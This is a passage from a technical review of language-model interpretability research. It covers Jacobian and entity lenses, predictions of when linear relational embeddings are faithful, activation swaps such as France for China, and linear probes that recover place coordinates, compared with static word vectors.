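Entities that often co-occur are also distributionally associated, so a good map may reflect that association rather than a well-learned fact. Co-occurrence counts cannot distinguish the two explanations, because Merullo and colleagues use co-occurrence as a proxy for statements of the fact, and earlier work had found this proxy fairly accurate. However, an LRE must at least produce the object that fits its relation. France often occurs with both *Paris* and *euro*, so a map that tracked only the strength of the association could not work for both capitals and currencies.

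The correlation also compares whole relations, which differ in more than frequency. Countries and their largest cities often occur together, but they also come from a short list of famous names, while the CEO relation has hundreds of possible answers. Showing that frequency itself makes a relation linear would require training models on text that differs only in how often the names occur together. The subjects' activations, like training text, can help predict which relations will be linear. Rohweder and colleagues can predict much of the variation in faithfulness from these activations without using the relation.

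## Readouts through the model's own vocabulary

An LRE or a probe can recover only the kinds of facts for which researchers have already collected examples, such as countries paired with their capitals. The logit lens needs no examples because it ranks the tokens in the model's vocabulary, but it treats a middle-layer activation as if it came from the final layer. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a lens that corrects for the layers in between, and Rohweder and colleagues then adapted it to entities.

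### The Jacobian lens

The correction uses the same kind of derivative as an LRE. Suppose one slightly changes $h_{\ell,t}$, the activation at token $t$ after layer $\ell$. The final-layer vectors then change at that token and at later ones, and a Jacobian matrix describes each of these changes. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, average the Jacobians over prompts, over starting tokens $t$ and over affected tokens $t'$:

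$$J_\ell = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{prompts},\;t,\;t' \ge t}\;\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

where $L$ is the final layer. They used 1,000 passages of 128 tokens from text resembling the model's training data. This gives one matrix per layer, which stands in for all the later layers:

$$\text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

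The top-ranked tokens of the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, are those that an activation tends to make the model produce, immediately or later in the text.

The activation at *France* pushes the model towards *Paris* in a question about capitals and towards *euro* in a question about money. Averaging over prompts weakens effects that depend on the question and keeps those that recur across many contexts. Averaging over later positions lets the lens pick up words the model might produce several tokens ahead, whereas the logit lens ranks candidates for the next token only.

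The logit lens is the special case of the J-lens in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. An LRE averages Jacobians too, but only from the subject to the answer position, over eight subjects for one relation. It also adds a constant that makes the right kind of answer, such as a city, likely. The J-lens has no constant and isn't fitted to a relation, so it can't be set to return a capital. It ranks *Paris* highly only if the activation promotes that word in general.

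Gurnee and colleagues mostly studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. When a question requires the model to identify Mars before giving its colour, the J-lens shows *color*, then *Mars*, then *red* at successive layers. The logit lens also shows *Mars* and *red*, but gives meaningless fragments in the layers before them. The tuned lens, which was fitted to match the model's final output, shows *red* almost throughout. Across six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, the J-lens recovered the steps best, though it was only modestly better than the logit lens on multi-step factual questions.

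In the first third of the network, J-lens readouts are mostly noise. Either the lens fails there or the activations contain little that the model could put into words. A separate experiment, which didn't use the lens, suggests that the activations do change at about that depth. Gurnee and colleagues put a mixture of two countries' embeddings at the end of sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". As they varied the proportions, the activation in early layers moved gradually from one country to the other. From about 38% of the way through the network, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other.

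### Swapping France for China

The J-lens can also edit an activation. Each token has a J-lens vector, which is its row of $W_U J_\ell$. To replace France with China, the researchers put the two countries' vectors side by side in a matrix $V$, find the activation's coordinates along them, and exchange the coordinates:

$$c = V^{\dagger} h, \qquad h_{\text{patched}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

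Here $\sigma$ swaps the two numbers. If $c$ is (5, 1), the edit subtracts four times the France vector and adds four times the China vector. The part of the activation perpendicular to both vectors stays the same.

Gurnee and colleagues made this swap at every token, over a band of middle layers, in prompts that named France and asked for different facts about it. The model answered with China's capital, language and continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that the model also gave the yuan as the currency.

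The swap often fails. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, it made the matching answer the model's first choice 76 times. Doubling the swap's strength raised this to 101. Countries worked best and number words worked poorly. Failures were most common when the original concept's vector was only weakly active before the swap.

Anthropic takes this as evidence of a single shared representation, since an edit to one of several question-specific copies should change only one answer. I don't think this follows, because the edit acts on every token and many layers, so it could change several copies at once if they all used the same direction. The result is good evidence that the model uses a common code for France across different questions, but weaker evidence that it stores only one copy.

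The J-lens can also find an entity that the prompt never names. Gurnee and colleagues took 90 two-step questions, including one whose unstated intermediate answer was China. For each intermediate, they built a probe direction by averaging activations from other prompts that implied it and subtracting the average over all intermediates. They split this direction into a combination of 25 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The J-lens part typically explained only 10% to 15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it redirected the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder redirected the answer in 28% of trials, which fell to 6% when the researchers held the J-lens coordinates fixed. A probe for China may therefore rely mainly on parts of the activation that have little effect on the answer.

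But recalling a simple fact may not normally require these vectors. Deleting the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token sharply reduced performance on multi-step reasoning but barely changed performance on multiple-choice questions. The researchers count one-step factual recall among the tasks that can proceed without the vectors. Yet swapping the vectors changes the model's answer about the capital of France, which is a one-step fact. Deletion probably leaves other information about France for the model to use, while a swap adds a strong signal for China that overrides it.

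Evidence from outside Anthropic is still limited. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports replicating some of the findings on an open-weight model, in a collection of commentaries that opens with one by Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* accepts that the method finds something significant, but warns against reading too much into after-the-fact explanations. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports a negative result on a much older and smaller model.

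### Names longer than one token

Like the logit lens, the J-lens can show a multi-token name only in pieces. For Tchaikovsky, it shows at best a fragment such as *tch*, and replacing that fragment with the start of *Beethoven* does not change the model's answer about the composer's nationality.

An earlier method, Patchscopes, allowed longer answers. As Barez and colleagues describe it, Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced it in 2024 to make a language model describe its own activations. The researcher copies an activation from one prompt and substitutes it for the activation at the question mark in another, such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?". The model then continues the pattern, ideally by writing out what the copied activation represents. Its answer can express things that a linear map cannot, but the copied activation may be unlike anything the model normally processes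 at that point. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, cite evidence that familiar word associations can also override the information in the activation. This is a serious problem for studying entities, because a plausible association with France might come from how the model processes the new prompt rather than from the activation being studied.

Gurnee and colleagues propose a template lens, which gives each word or name its own vector. For a word $w$, they collect passages that naturally lead up to it and average the activations just before it would appear. They then compute

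$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

where $\mu_w$ is the average for that word, $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance over all the passages, and $\lambda$ is a small stabilising constant. Swapping the vectors for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changed the answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. But the researcher has to choose the vocabulary in advance, and like the tuned lens, this method sometimes skips the intermediate step and shows the final answer.

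Gong and colleagues avoid the fixed vocabulary with their Concept Lens, which takes highly ranked first tokens from the J-lens and prompts the model to complete them into candidate phrases, given the original prompt. It then puts each candidate into a standard sentence, derives a vector from the resulting activations, and ranks the candidates by how well their vectors match the original activation.

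They tested it on 2,400 prompts in each of five models. The correct concept reached the top ten in at least one middle layer for 36.6% of prompts on average, compared with 21.7% for the template lens. Switching to a different token-level lens, the R-lens, raised this to 54.5%. When they added the correct concept to the candidates by hand, the success rate was 80% to 99%, depending on the model and lens, so the main difficulty is proposing the right name. The model also sees the original prompt when it proposes candidates, so it may find some by solving the question again. The scoring step checks candidates against the activation, which should limit this problem but may not remove it.

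### How far ahead the J-lens looks

In principle, the J-lens covers every later position in a passage. In practice, a small share of positions dominates the average, according to Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*. They measured the influence of each position on each later one by the squared size of its Jacobian:

$$E_\ell(t,t') = \left\lVert \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \right\rVert^2$$

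In Qwen3-8B, the values were largest where $t'$ was close to $t$, or at a few positions that influence many others or receive influence from many others. A J-lens readout may therefore mostly reflect the next few words and a few unusually influential tokens.

Yan and colleagues tried building the lens from only the most influential pairs of positions. Using the top 20% raised the average number of places in a prompt where an intermediate concept reached the top ten from 18.7 to 22.1. But on multi-step factual questions, the task closest to entity associations, the average fell slightly, from 16.6 to 16.4. Leaving out each position's effect on its own output weakened both next-token prediction and, on average, the recovery of intermediate concepts, so they could not separate the two. They tested only one model and describe the work as unfinished.

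They also explain why averaging derivatives should work at all. If the activations followed a multivariate normal distribution, the average Jacobian would equal the slope of the best linear regression from the activation $h$ to the average later output $f(h)$:

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathrm{Cov}\big(f(h),h\big)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

The J-lens would then be the same as a fitted linear map, even though it comes from derivatives. But real activations are not normally distributed, and the later layers are not linear. Yan and colleagues found that both sources of error were larger in earlier layers, which may explain why the lens fails there.

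### The entity lens

Ordinary text is poorly suited to studying what a model associates with a particular country, because most of its words are not countries. The entity lens of Rohweder and colleagues therefore replaces the varied passages with one prompt, "{} is known for", with an entity's name in place of the braces. It computes Jacobians at a set of reference entities of the same type, such as other countries. Each Jacobian $J_i$ is the derivative of the final-layer vector at the end of the prompt with respect to the activation at the end of a reference name.

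Let $s_e$ be the activation for the entity of interest and $s_i$ the activation for a reference. The lens has a plain and a contrastive version:

$$\mathrm{EL}_{\text{plain}}(e) = \operatorname{mean}_i\big[J_i s_e\big], \qquad \mathrm{EL}_{\text{contrastive}}(e) = \operatorname{mean}_i\big[J_i(s_e - s_i)\big]$$

Normalising the vector as usual and multiplying it by the unembedding matrix gives a ranking of the vocabulary. The contrastive version is the subject-dependent part of an LRE, with a different prompt and without the constant anchor. Without the anchor, the scaling factor $\beta$ does not affect the ranking. Rohweder and colleagues hoped that the subtraction would remove what countries have in common, so that for Russia, *vodka* and *Kremlin* would rank above *Europe*.

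They then used the lens to predict how faithful an LRE would be. For each subject, they recorded the model's own answer $m_e$ to a relation's prompt and looked up its rank in the entity lens. The score for relation $r$ is

$$A_r = -\operatorname{median}_e\,\log_{10}\operatorname{rank}_{\mathrm{EL}(e)}(m_e)$$

A score of −1 means the answer typically ranks about tenth, and a score of −4 means it typically ranks about 10,000th. The table gives contrastive scores for OLMo-3-7B and the corresponding ranks, rounded.

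| Relation | Score | Typical rank of the answer | LRE faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| City → country | −0.48 | 3 | 0.89 |
| Country → largest city | −0.81 | 6 | 0.92 |
| Country → capital | −0.85 | 7 | 0.88 |
| Country → language | −1.22 | 17 | 1.00 |
| Landmark → country | −1.69 | 50 | 0.80 |
| Product → company | −1.88 | 80 | 0.68 |
| Landmark → continent | −2.43 | 270 | 0.92 |
| Person → father | −3.71 | 5,000 | 0.07 |
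| Company → headquarters | −4.23 | 17,000 | 0.54 |
| Country → currency | −4.49 | 31,000 | 0.40 |
| Company → CEO | −4.50 | 32,000 | 0.05 |

Across 28 relations, the score had a rank correlation of $\rho = 0.74$ with faithfulness. The correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when each type of subject was left out in turn. It rose to 0.78 after controlling for how common the answer tokens are and how many subjects share each answer.

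Some of the underlying numbers are rough, because the LRE's layer and $\beta$ were chosen to work best on the same subjects used to score it, and several relations had fewer than ten test subjects. The correlation is also sensitive to scoring. For two relations about presidents, the LRE and the model were at first scored as agreeing perfectly because both output a space before the year. Correcting this was clearly right, but without the correction the overall correlation would have been 0.42.

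### French people as references

The contrastive version depends heavily on the choice of references. Rohweder and colleagues showed this for people's native languages by keeping the same 61 French speakers as subjects and changing only the eight reference people.

| Reference people | Median rank of *French*, contrastive | Median rank of *French*, plain |
|---|---|---|
| 8 non-French | 47 | 64 |
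| 8 from other relations | 102 | 70 |
| 4 French, 4 non-French | 115 | 82 |
| 8 French | 665 | 55 |

If the references are French too, subtracting their activations removes much of what would have promoted *French*. The plain version subtracts nothing, so its ranks change little. For 23 subjects who were not French, the French references gave the best contrastive results. The model's own answer typically ranked about sixth with these references and about 93rd with the non-French ones.

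The same problem should arise with places. A contrastive lens that compares the Eiffel Tower with other French landmarks would tend to hide its country, while one that compares it with other towers might hide that it is a tower. No set of references can be neutral for every relation, so Rohweder and colleagues prefer the plain version. The plain version also had a slightly higher correlation with faithfulness in OLMo-3-7B (0.77), but the difference between the versions was not statistically clear in any model they tested.

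### Other models and simpler predictors

The entity lens predicted LRE faithfulness in all seven models, but it was not always the best predictor. The table shows the rank correlations.

| Model | Contrastive entity lens | Plain entity lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3 8B Base | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
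| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.50 | 0.51 | −0.20 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

The logit lens did better than both versions in Qwen3 8B and in GPT-J, the model for which Hernandez and colleagues developed the LRE. It roughly tied with both versions in Mistral. So the new Jacobians help a great deal in some models and not at all in others.

The correlation also depends on the prompt. In Qwen3 8B, adding a blank line before the name raised the contrastive version's correlation from 0.34 to 0.66, apparently because this model produces unusually large activations at the first token. Rohweder and colleagues made this change after seeing the low result and used it for four of the seven models.

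They also tested Geva and colleagues' attributes rate, which counts related words among the logit lens's top tokens. Its correlation with faithfulness was close to zero or negative in every model. An activation can therefore promote many words related to an entity without making any particular fact easy to extract with a linear map.

Rohweder and colleagues also compared the entity lens with counts of how many of OLMo's training documents contain each name. The object's frequency was the best predictor of faithfulness among their frequency measures, with a correlation of 0.57. The share of documents mentioning the subject that also mention the object came second, at 0.55. The correlation was 0.46 for the frequency of the two together and only 0.14 for the subject's frequency.

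These correlations are lower than the 0.82 that Merullo and colleagues found for co-occurrence in other OLMo models. But they predicted the success of edits rather than faithfulness, and counted names that appeared together in a training sequence rather than in a document. The entity lens is a better predictor than frequency in this comparison, but frequency may still be a cause of what the lens measures.

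### Combining the parts of an LRE

If an LRE's constant encodes the relation and its other term encodes the subject, it should be possible to combine parts from different LREs. Rohweder and colleagues tested this on 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, such as Australia and Brazil. The model correctly named both the capital and the largest city for all 22.

They kept the whole constant term $b_\beta$ from the capital LRE, which they call the anchor in this test, and replaced the subject term $\beta W s$. The three replacements came from the largest-city LRE, the plain entity lens, and a prompt about the country's currency. They did the same for largest cities and, without the currency prompt, for athletes' sports and playing positions.

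| Correct answers | Original LRE | Subject term from the paired relation | Subject term from the entity lens | Subject term from the currency prompt | Anchor alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital (of 22) | 12 | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Largest city (of 22) | 12 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Playing position (of 24) | 19 | 21 | 18 | – | 7 |
| Sport (of 24) | 22 | 21 | 21 | – | 6 |

Combining the capital anchor with the subject term from the largest-city LRE still produced 12 capitals, so the anchor evidently determined which kind of city to name. The country had to come from the subject term, because the anchor alone produced no capitals and substituting another subject's entity-lens output also produced none.

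The entity lens is a less successful substitute. It works almost as well as the original for sports but recovers only seven capitals, about as many as the currency prompt. For countries, the subject term therefore seems to depend partly on the relation. The entity lens recovered between one and eight capitals, depending on which reference countries the researchers used to build the anchor.

Even the original LRE got only 12 of the 22 capitals right. Many of these countries were not in the usual dataset, and the mistakes include *Paris* for both Morocco and Ivory Coast. A better test would use the father and mother relations, since both answers are people and the type of answer would not reveal the relation. But the LREs for those relations almost never produce the right answer, so there would be nothing to recombine.

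### Whether linearity belongs to the subject

Rohweder and colleagues conclude that whether an LRE works depends largely on what the subject's activation already contains, and less on the relation. They propose that this is due to salience. A linear map should work well if the subject readily brings the answer to mind, which for a model means that the subject's activation strongly promotes the answer before anyone asks for it.

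To check that the lens measures salience, the researchers had the model write freely about each entity and recorded how often the correct object appeared. Across 14 relations, this frequency correlated at 0.57 with how often the lens ranked the object in its top five. As expected, the model mentioned a city's country far more often (96% of the time) than a person's father (11%). But it mentioned a country's capital 29% of the time and its currency 20% of the time, a small difference compared with the gap in LRE faithfulness, which is 88% for capitals and 40% for currencies.

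The explanation also works less well for relations with very few or very many possible answers. With few answers, an LRE can be faithful even if the subject's activation contains little information about the right one. The continent relation has a faithfulness of 0.92, although the correct continent typically ranks about 270th in the lens. For universities, a map that always output *University* would agree with the model for 59% of people, the same as the LRE's faithfulness. These LREs do better than the lens predicts, but they may be outputting likely answers based on the relation alone.

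Rohweder and colleagues give the gender of a first name as another example, since there are only two answers, but whether the example holds depends on how one scores the lens. If only the model's exact answer counts, the LRE does better than predicted. The main correlation uses scoring that also accepts other words for the same gender. Under that scoring, the answer typically ranks about 11th, and the LRE's faithfulness of 0.53 is worse than predicted.

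LREs for fathers, mothers and CEOs do even worse than the lens results would suggest. These relations have hundreds of possible answers, and each answer usually belongs to one subject. Capitals are also unique to their countries, yet their LRE works well, so the number of possible answers, or how well known they are, may matter more than whether subjects share them. The failures don't directly contradict the salience account, because these answers also rank low in the lens, but they suggest that low salience is not the only obstacle.

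A more basic problem is that LREs for relations with the same subjects can differ widely in faithfulness. For countries, faithfulness is 1.00 for language and 0.40 for currency. For people, it is 0.95 for their sport and 0.07 for their father, although these relations cover different sets of people. If linearity depended only on the subject, the country relations should give similar results. The entity lens can distinguish them only because the score uses the model's answer to each relation. One can build the lens without knowing the relation, but must know it to choose which token to look up.

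I think the evidence better supports a narrower claim, that linearity depends on how strongly a subject's activation promotes a particular attribute. For example, France's activation may promote *Paris* much more strongly than *euro*. This would also explain why the subject's frequency in the training data predicts linearity so poorly, since a famous entity can still have obscure attributes.

Even this claim has weak support for individual facts. If salience explains linearity, then within one relation the LRE should work best for the subjects whose answers the lens ranks highest. The median correlation between the two rankings was only 0.24, and for universities it was −0.40. Rohweder and colleagues attribute much of these low correlations to names that the model confuses with other entities and to uninformative first tokens such as *University*, so better data might reveal a stronger relationship.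 At present, the entity lens is much better at predicting which relations have a good linear map than which subjects the map will work for.

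## Probes for geographic location and the comparison with word vectors

A vocabulary lens ranks tokens, so it can show *France* for the Eiffel Tower but not a numerical latitude such as 48.9 degrees north. To recover coordinates, researchers fit a linear probe that predicts them from the model's activations. When the model is given only place names, the probe's predictions can form a recognisable map of the world. Researchers disagree about what a model must contain for this to work, because static word vectors produce maps too.

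Word vectors did about as well as language models in an early comparison. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard put the names of 3,527 cities into short sentences such as "He lives in X". They averaged the activations over the name's tokens and the last four layers, and fitted probes to predict each city's coordinates. The table gives the average error in kilometres for held-out cities.

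| Source of the vectors | Linear probe | Probe with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 3,447 | 2,612 |
| BERT | 3,780 | 4,195 |
| BERT-large | 3,077 | 3,315 |
| RoBERTa | 4,148 | 4,278 |
| RoBERTa-large | 3,686 | 3,876 |
| GPT-2 | 4,498 | 4,613 |

With shuffled coordinates, the linear probe's error was about 6,900 km, so all six sources contain some geographic information. But an error of 3,000 km is only small enough to identify the right continent. Only BERT-large beat the word vectors, and only with the linear probe. GPT-2, the only model here that generates text from left to right, performed worst. The larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa did better than the smaller ones, so much larger models might still outperform the word vectors.

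### Forty thousand places in Llama-2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) collected 39,585 places, including cities, lakes, islands and buildings, from a database built on Wikipedia. They left out places whose articles few people read. They ran each place's name through Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and recorded the activation at the name's last token.

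Let $A$ be the matrix of activations, with one row per place, and $Y$ the matrix of true latitudes and longitudes. Their probe is a ridge regression, whose solution is

$$\hat{W} = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1} A^\top Y$$

where $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large weights. The score for each coordinate is the share of its variance that the probe explains on held-out places:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

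A probe that always gives the average latitude scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. At 60% of the way through the model, the average score for latitude and longitude was 0.881, 0.896 and 0.911 for the three sizes of Llama-2. A probe with a hidden layer of 256 neurons scored less than 0.03 higher, so a linear probe could recover nearly all of the information that the nonlinear one found. Scores rose steadily over the first half of the layers and then levelled off, much as the enrichment account would suggest. Scores were lower on finer maps, with the largest model reaching only 0.359 for places in New York City.

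Asking for the coordinates before giving the name barely changed the scores. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered them noticeably, and writing the name in capitals lowered them somewhat less.

About a quarter of the place names included a state or province. Gurnee and Tegmark moved it to the front, as in "Iowa's Dallas County", so that the probe would not read the activation at *Iowa* itself. But attention can still carry information about *Iowa* forward to *County*, so for these names the probe may partly recover a location that was already in the text.

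A flat map also splits the world at the 180th meridian, where neighbouring places have longitudes of opposite sign. The blog post *There is a globe in your LLM* (jacob_drori, 2024) avoided this by fitting a probe to three-dimensional positions on a sphere. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average error was 535 miles (about 860 km), measured in a straight line through the Earth. The dataset left out about 7,000 places whose country the model could not name, which probably removed many of the worst errors.

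### How country labels can produce a map

Gurnee and Tegmark raise a serious objection to their own result. Suppose an activation encodes only which country a place is in, using one direction per country, and nothing about how the countries are arranged. A linear probe can then add up those directions, weighting each by its country's average latitude:

$$\hat{y}(h) = \sum_c \varphi_c\, m_c(h)$$

Here $m_c(h)$ is 1 if the place is in country $c$ and 0 otherwise, and $\varphi_c$ is the average latitude of that country's places in the training data. Longitude works the same way.

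In a hypothetical example with six cities, the probe has learned average coordinates of 47° N, 2° E for France; 37° N, 137° E for Japan; and 16° S, 46° W for Brazil.

| City | True position | Predicted position |
|---|---|---|
| Lille | 51° N, 3° E | 47° N, 2° E |
| Marseille | 43° N, 5° E | 47° N, 2° E |
| Sapporo | 43° N, 141° E | 37° N, 137° E |
| Fukuoka | 34° N, 130° E | 37° N, 137° E |
| Recife | 8° S, 35° W | 16° S, 46° W |
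| Porto Alegre | 30° S, 51° W | 16° S, 46° W |

For latitude, the squared errors add up to 337, while the squared distances from the average latitude add up to 5,471. That gives an $R^2$ of 0.94, and the same calculation for longitude gives 0.99. Yet the probe places Lille and Marseille at exactly the same point. The arrangement of the three countries comes entirely from the coordinates the researcher supplied when fitting the probe. With real activations, noise would scatter the cities around each country's average, so the predictions on a world map would look like three countries with cities spread across them.

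In *World Properties without World Models*, Elan Barenholtz gave an "oracle" the true country of each held-out place in Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset and had it predict the average coordinates of that country's training places. Its $R^2$ was 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than for any of the Llama-2 probes. A predictor can therefore reach an $R^2$ of 0.9 without any information about where a place is within its country.

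To test the objection, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when fitting the probe. They measured the error for each place as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random guessing would give 0.5. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the error averaged 0.071 when the country was included in the probe's training data and 0.164 when it was left out. The probes tended to put an unseen country in the right direction relative to the others, but at the wrong absolute position. A probe that had only learned a list of country averages would have had no basis for placing an unseen country. But the model could also encode larger regions, such as Western Europe or the tropics, which would let the probe place the country roughly where it belongs. Gurnee and Tegmark accept this and call the evidence weak.

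They also left out one type of place at a time, such as natural landmarks, and the error rose only from 0.113 to 0.147. Cities and landmarks evidently share much of the same representation of location. This doesn't answer the objection, though, because they could also share a direction for "in France".

### Space neurons

A probe may find a direction that the model itself never uses. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore searched for feed-forward neurons whose input or output weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe. They found individual neurons that track the location of places of every type, although nobody had trained those neurons on coordinates. They regard these "space neurons" as very strong evidence that the model uses location information.

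They then set single neurons in Llama-2-7B to zero while the model processed Wikipedia articles, and listed the ten predictions that worsened most. For one neuron, all ten were about climate or temperature. In the worst case, the probability of *Aw*, the code for a tropical savanna climate, fell to about an eighth of its previous value. For another neuron, the correct word in five of the ten was *Europe*, including in sentences about Mount Etna and the continent's highest mountain.

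So the neurons affect predictions about geography, but it is less clear whether they encode coordinates. Climate depends on latitude, which fits a coordinate code, but a neuron that helps to produce *Europe* may just detect European places. It would still correlate with latitude and longitude, because Europe is in one part of the map. In a more direct experiment, Gurnee and Tegmark set a time neuron to different values, which changed the decade that the model gave for a song, a film and a book. They did not do the same with a space neuron.

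### Pushing Tokyo towards Buenos Aires

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, edited the location directly. They gave GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, prompts of the form "[city] is located in the country of". After layer 12, they took the activation at the last token of the city's name and changed it in small steps along the gradient of a location probe's error:

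$$h_{t+1} = h_t - \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(f(h_t), y)}{\partial h_t}$$

where $f$ is the probe, $y$ is the city's true position and $\mathcal{L}$ is the error. Each step moves the decoded position closer to the truth. Reversing the sign moves it away.

The model's accuracy at naming the right country rose by only 0.18 percentage points after 80 steps towards the true position, but fell by about 50 points, to nearly zero, after 80 steps away from it. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already doing about as well as it could, so that better location information made little difference.

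The collapse is weaker evidence than it looks. An edit towards the true position has little left to correct once it gets there, but an edit away from it can continue indefinitely, so the edit away may have been far larger. Large changes of almost any kind can ruin a model's answer. Chen and colleagues did find that random noise made no difference in a related experiment, but there a separate classifier predicted the country from GPT-Neo's last layer, and the model did not have to write the answer.

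In that experiment they also tried to move the model's representation of Tokyo to Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores rose for Argentina and Brazil and fell for Japan, China and South Korea, but not by enough to change the answer. Chen and colleagues take this to confirm that the country prediction uses latitude and longitude. But the same pattern would appear if the model encoded only each city's country. If the probe's latitude direction is a sum of country directions weighted by latitude, then pushing an activation south and west along the probe strengthens the directions for southern and western countries and weakens those for Japan and its neighbours. A better test of whether the model uses coordinates would be to move a city within its own country and check whether the model's predictions of nearby towns change.

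### Looking for geography without a probe

A fitted probe can itself supply the geography, so it helps to look for spatial structure without one. Chen and colleagues compared the distances between countries' activations in GPT-Neo with the real distances between the countries. The average rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$, which runs from −1 to 1) was only about 0.2.

De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025), in *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, borrowed a tool from geography. Moran's $I$ measures whether nearby places have similar values of some quantity $a$:

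$$I = \frac{n}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}} \cdot \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}(a_i - \bar{a})(a_j - \bar{a})}{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}$$

The weight $w_{ij}$ is large for neighbouring places and small or zero for distant ones. $I$ is close to 0 if the values are scattered at random and rises towards 1 if high values cluster together on the map.

They applied it to about 20,000 places in Britain and Northern Ireland, Italy and four north-eastern US states, using three layers of Mistral-7B. The vectors came from a point inside each layer, between attention and the feed-forward network. Of the 12,288 components, 15% had an $I$ of at least 0.3. Some of this is automatic because the researchers averaged over the whole prompt, which included the name of the province, state or country, so places in the same province shared some of the same words. But some components changed gradually from the north of Italy to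 the south, although the prompts never mentioned north or south.

De Sabbata and colleagues then decomposed the middle layer with a sparse autoencoder. More than 99.5% of its 32,768 features were zero for every place, leaving about 150 that were active for at least one. Of all the features, 67 had strong spatial clustering. They take this small number as a sign that geographical information is sparse and diffuse, but it is a large share of the active features. Their clearest examples correspond to regions, such as southern Italy. This fits a conjecture by Gurnee and Tegmark that models locate a place by combining regions of different sizes. That would give a model something close to coordinates only if some of the regions were small enough, rather than all being countries and other large regions.

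### The same places in word vectors

Gurnee and Tegmark knew that word vectors contain some geographic information, but they dismissed the earlier evidence as weak and limited to a few hundred well-known cities, and they did not test word vectors on their own dataset. Barenholtz ran that test with the same places, the same split into training and test sets, and the same kind of probe. Each place is represented by the average of the static vectors for the words in its name, so "Eiffel Tower" gets the average of the vectors for *Eiffel* and *Tower*.

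Averaged over the two coordinates, $R^2$ was 0.50 with GloVe vectors, 0.56 with Word2Vec and 0.59 with fastText. These values are well below Llama-2's 0.88 to 0.91, but the fixed word vectors still reach more than half of Llama-2's $R^2$.

To see where the rest comes from, Barenholtz extracted activations from Llama-2-7B and from Pythia-2.8B, a smaller open model, and scored probes trained on them on the same held-out places as GloVe and Word2Vec. The last column of the table shows how well each probe orders places within a country. It is the correlation between predicted and true coordinates after subtracting each country's average from both, so a probe that distinguished only between countries would score zero. Each cell gives latitude, then longitude.

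| Vector for each place | $R^2$ | Order within countries |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average over the name | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.06 / 0.05 |
| Word2Vec, average over the name | 0.54 / 0.57 | 0.08 / 0.06 |
| Llama-2-7B, last token before any layer | 0.49 / 0.56 | 0.10 / 0.05 |
| Llama-2-7B, average of the input embeddings | 0.53 / 0.60 | 0.10 / 0.08 |
| Pythia-2.8B, selected layer | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.20 / 0.12 |
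| Llama-2-7B, selected layer | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.35 / 0.23 |
| Average position of the true country | 0.96 / 0.97 | – |

The score in the third row is surprisingly high. Before the first layer, the vector at *Tower* is the same for the Eiffel Tower and Tokyo Tower, so the probe can use only the last token of each name. Name endings evidently carry a good deal of information about which part of the world a name comes from. Averaging the embeddings of all the tokens raises the score a little, but Llama-2 still does only about as well as the word vectors. The scores in the later layers are much higher, so the layers must add something beyond bringing the pieces of the name together.

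Barenholtz also looked for words whose similarity to a place name correlates with the place's location. Names of places further east are more similar to words in British spelling, such as *learnt* and *organising*, while names of places further west are more similar to names of American universities, such as *Purdue*. Names of southern places are more similar to *dengue* and *Mozambican*. A probe can combine hundreds of these indirect hints to estimate a place's coordinates.

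### Why word statistics contain a map

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically why this should work. They assume that the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of two place names depends only on the distance between the places:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j) = \log \tilde{C}\big(\mathrm{dist}(x_i, x_j)\big)$$

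Here $x_i$ is the position of place $i$ and $\tilde{C}$ is some function of distance. For evenly spaced places on a map that wraps around at the edges, they prove that the word vectors consist of waves. The largest component rises and falls once across the map, and smaller components do so more often.

A linear probe can add the waves up to recover a position. On a line from −1 to 1, for example,

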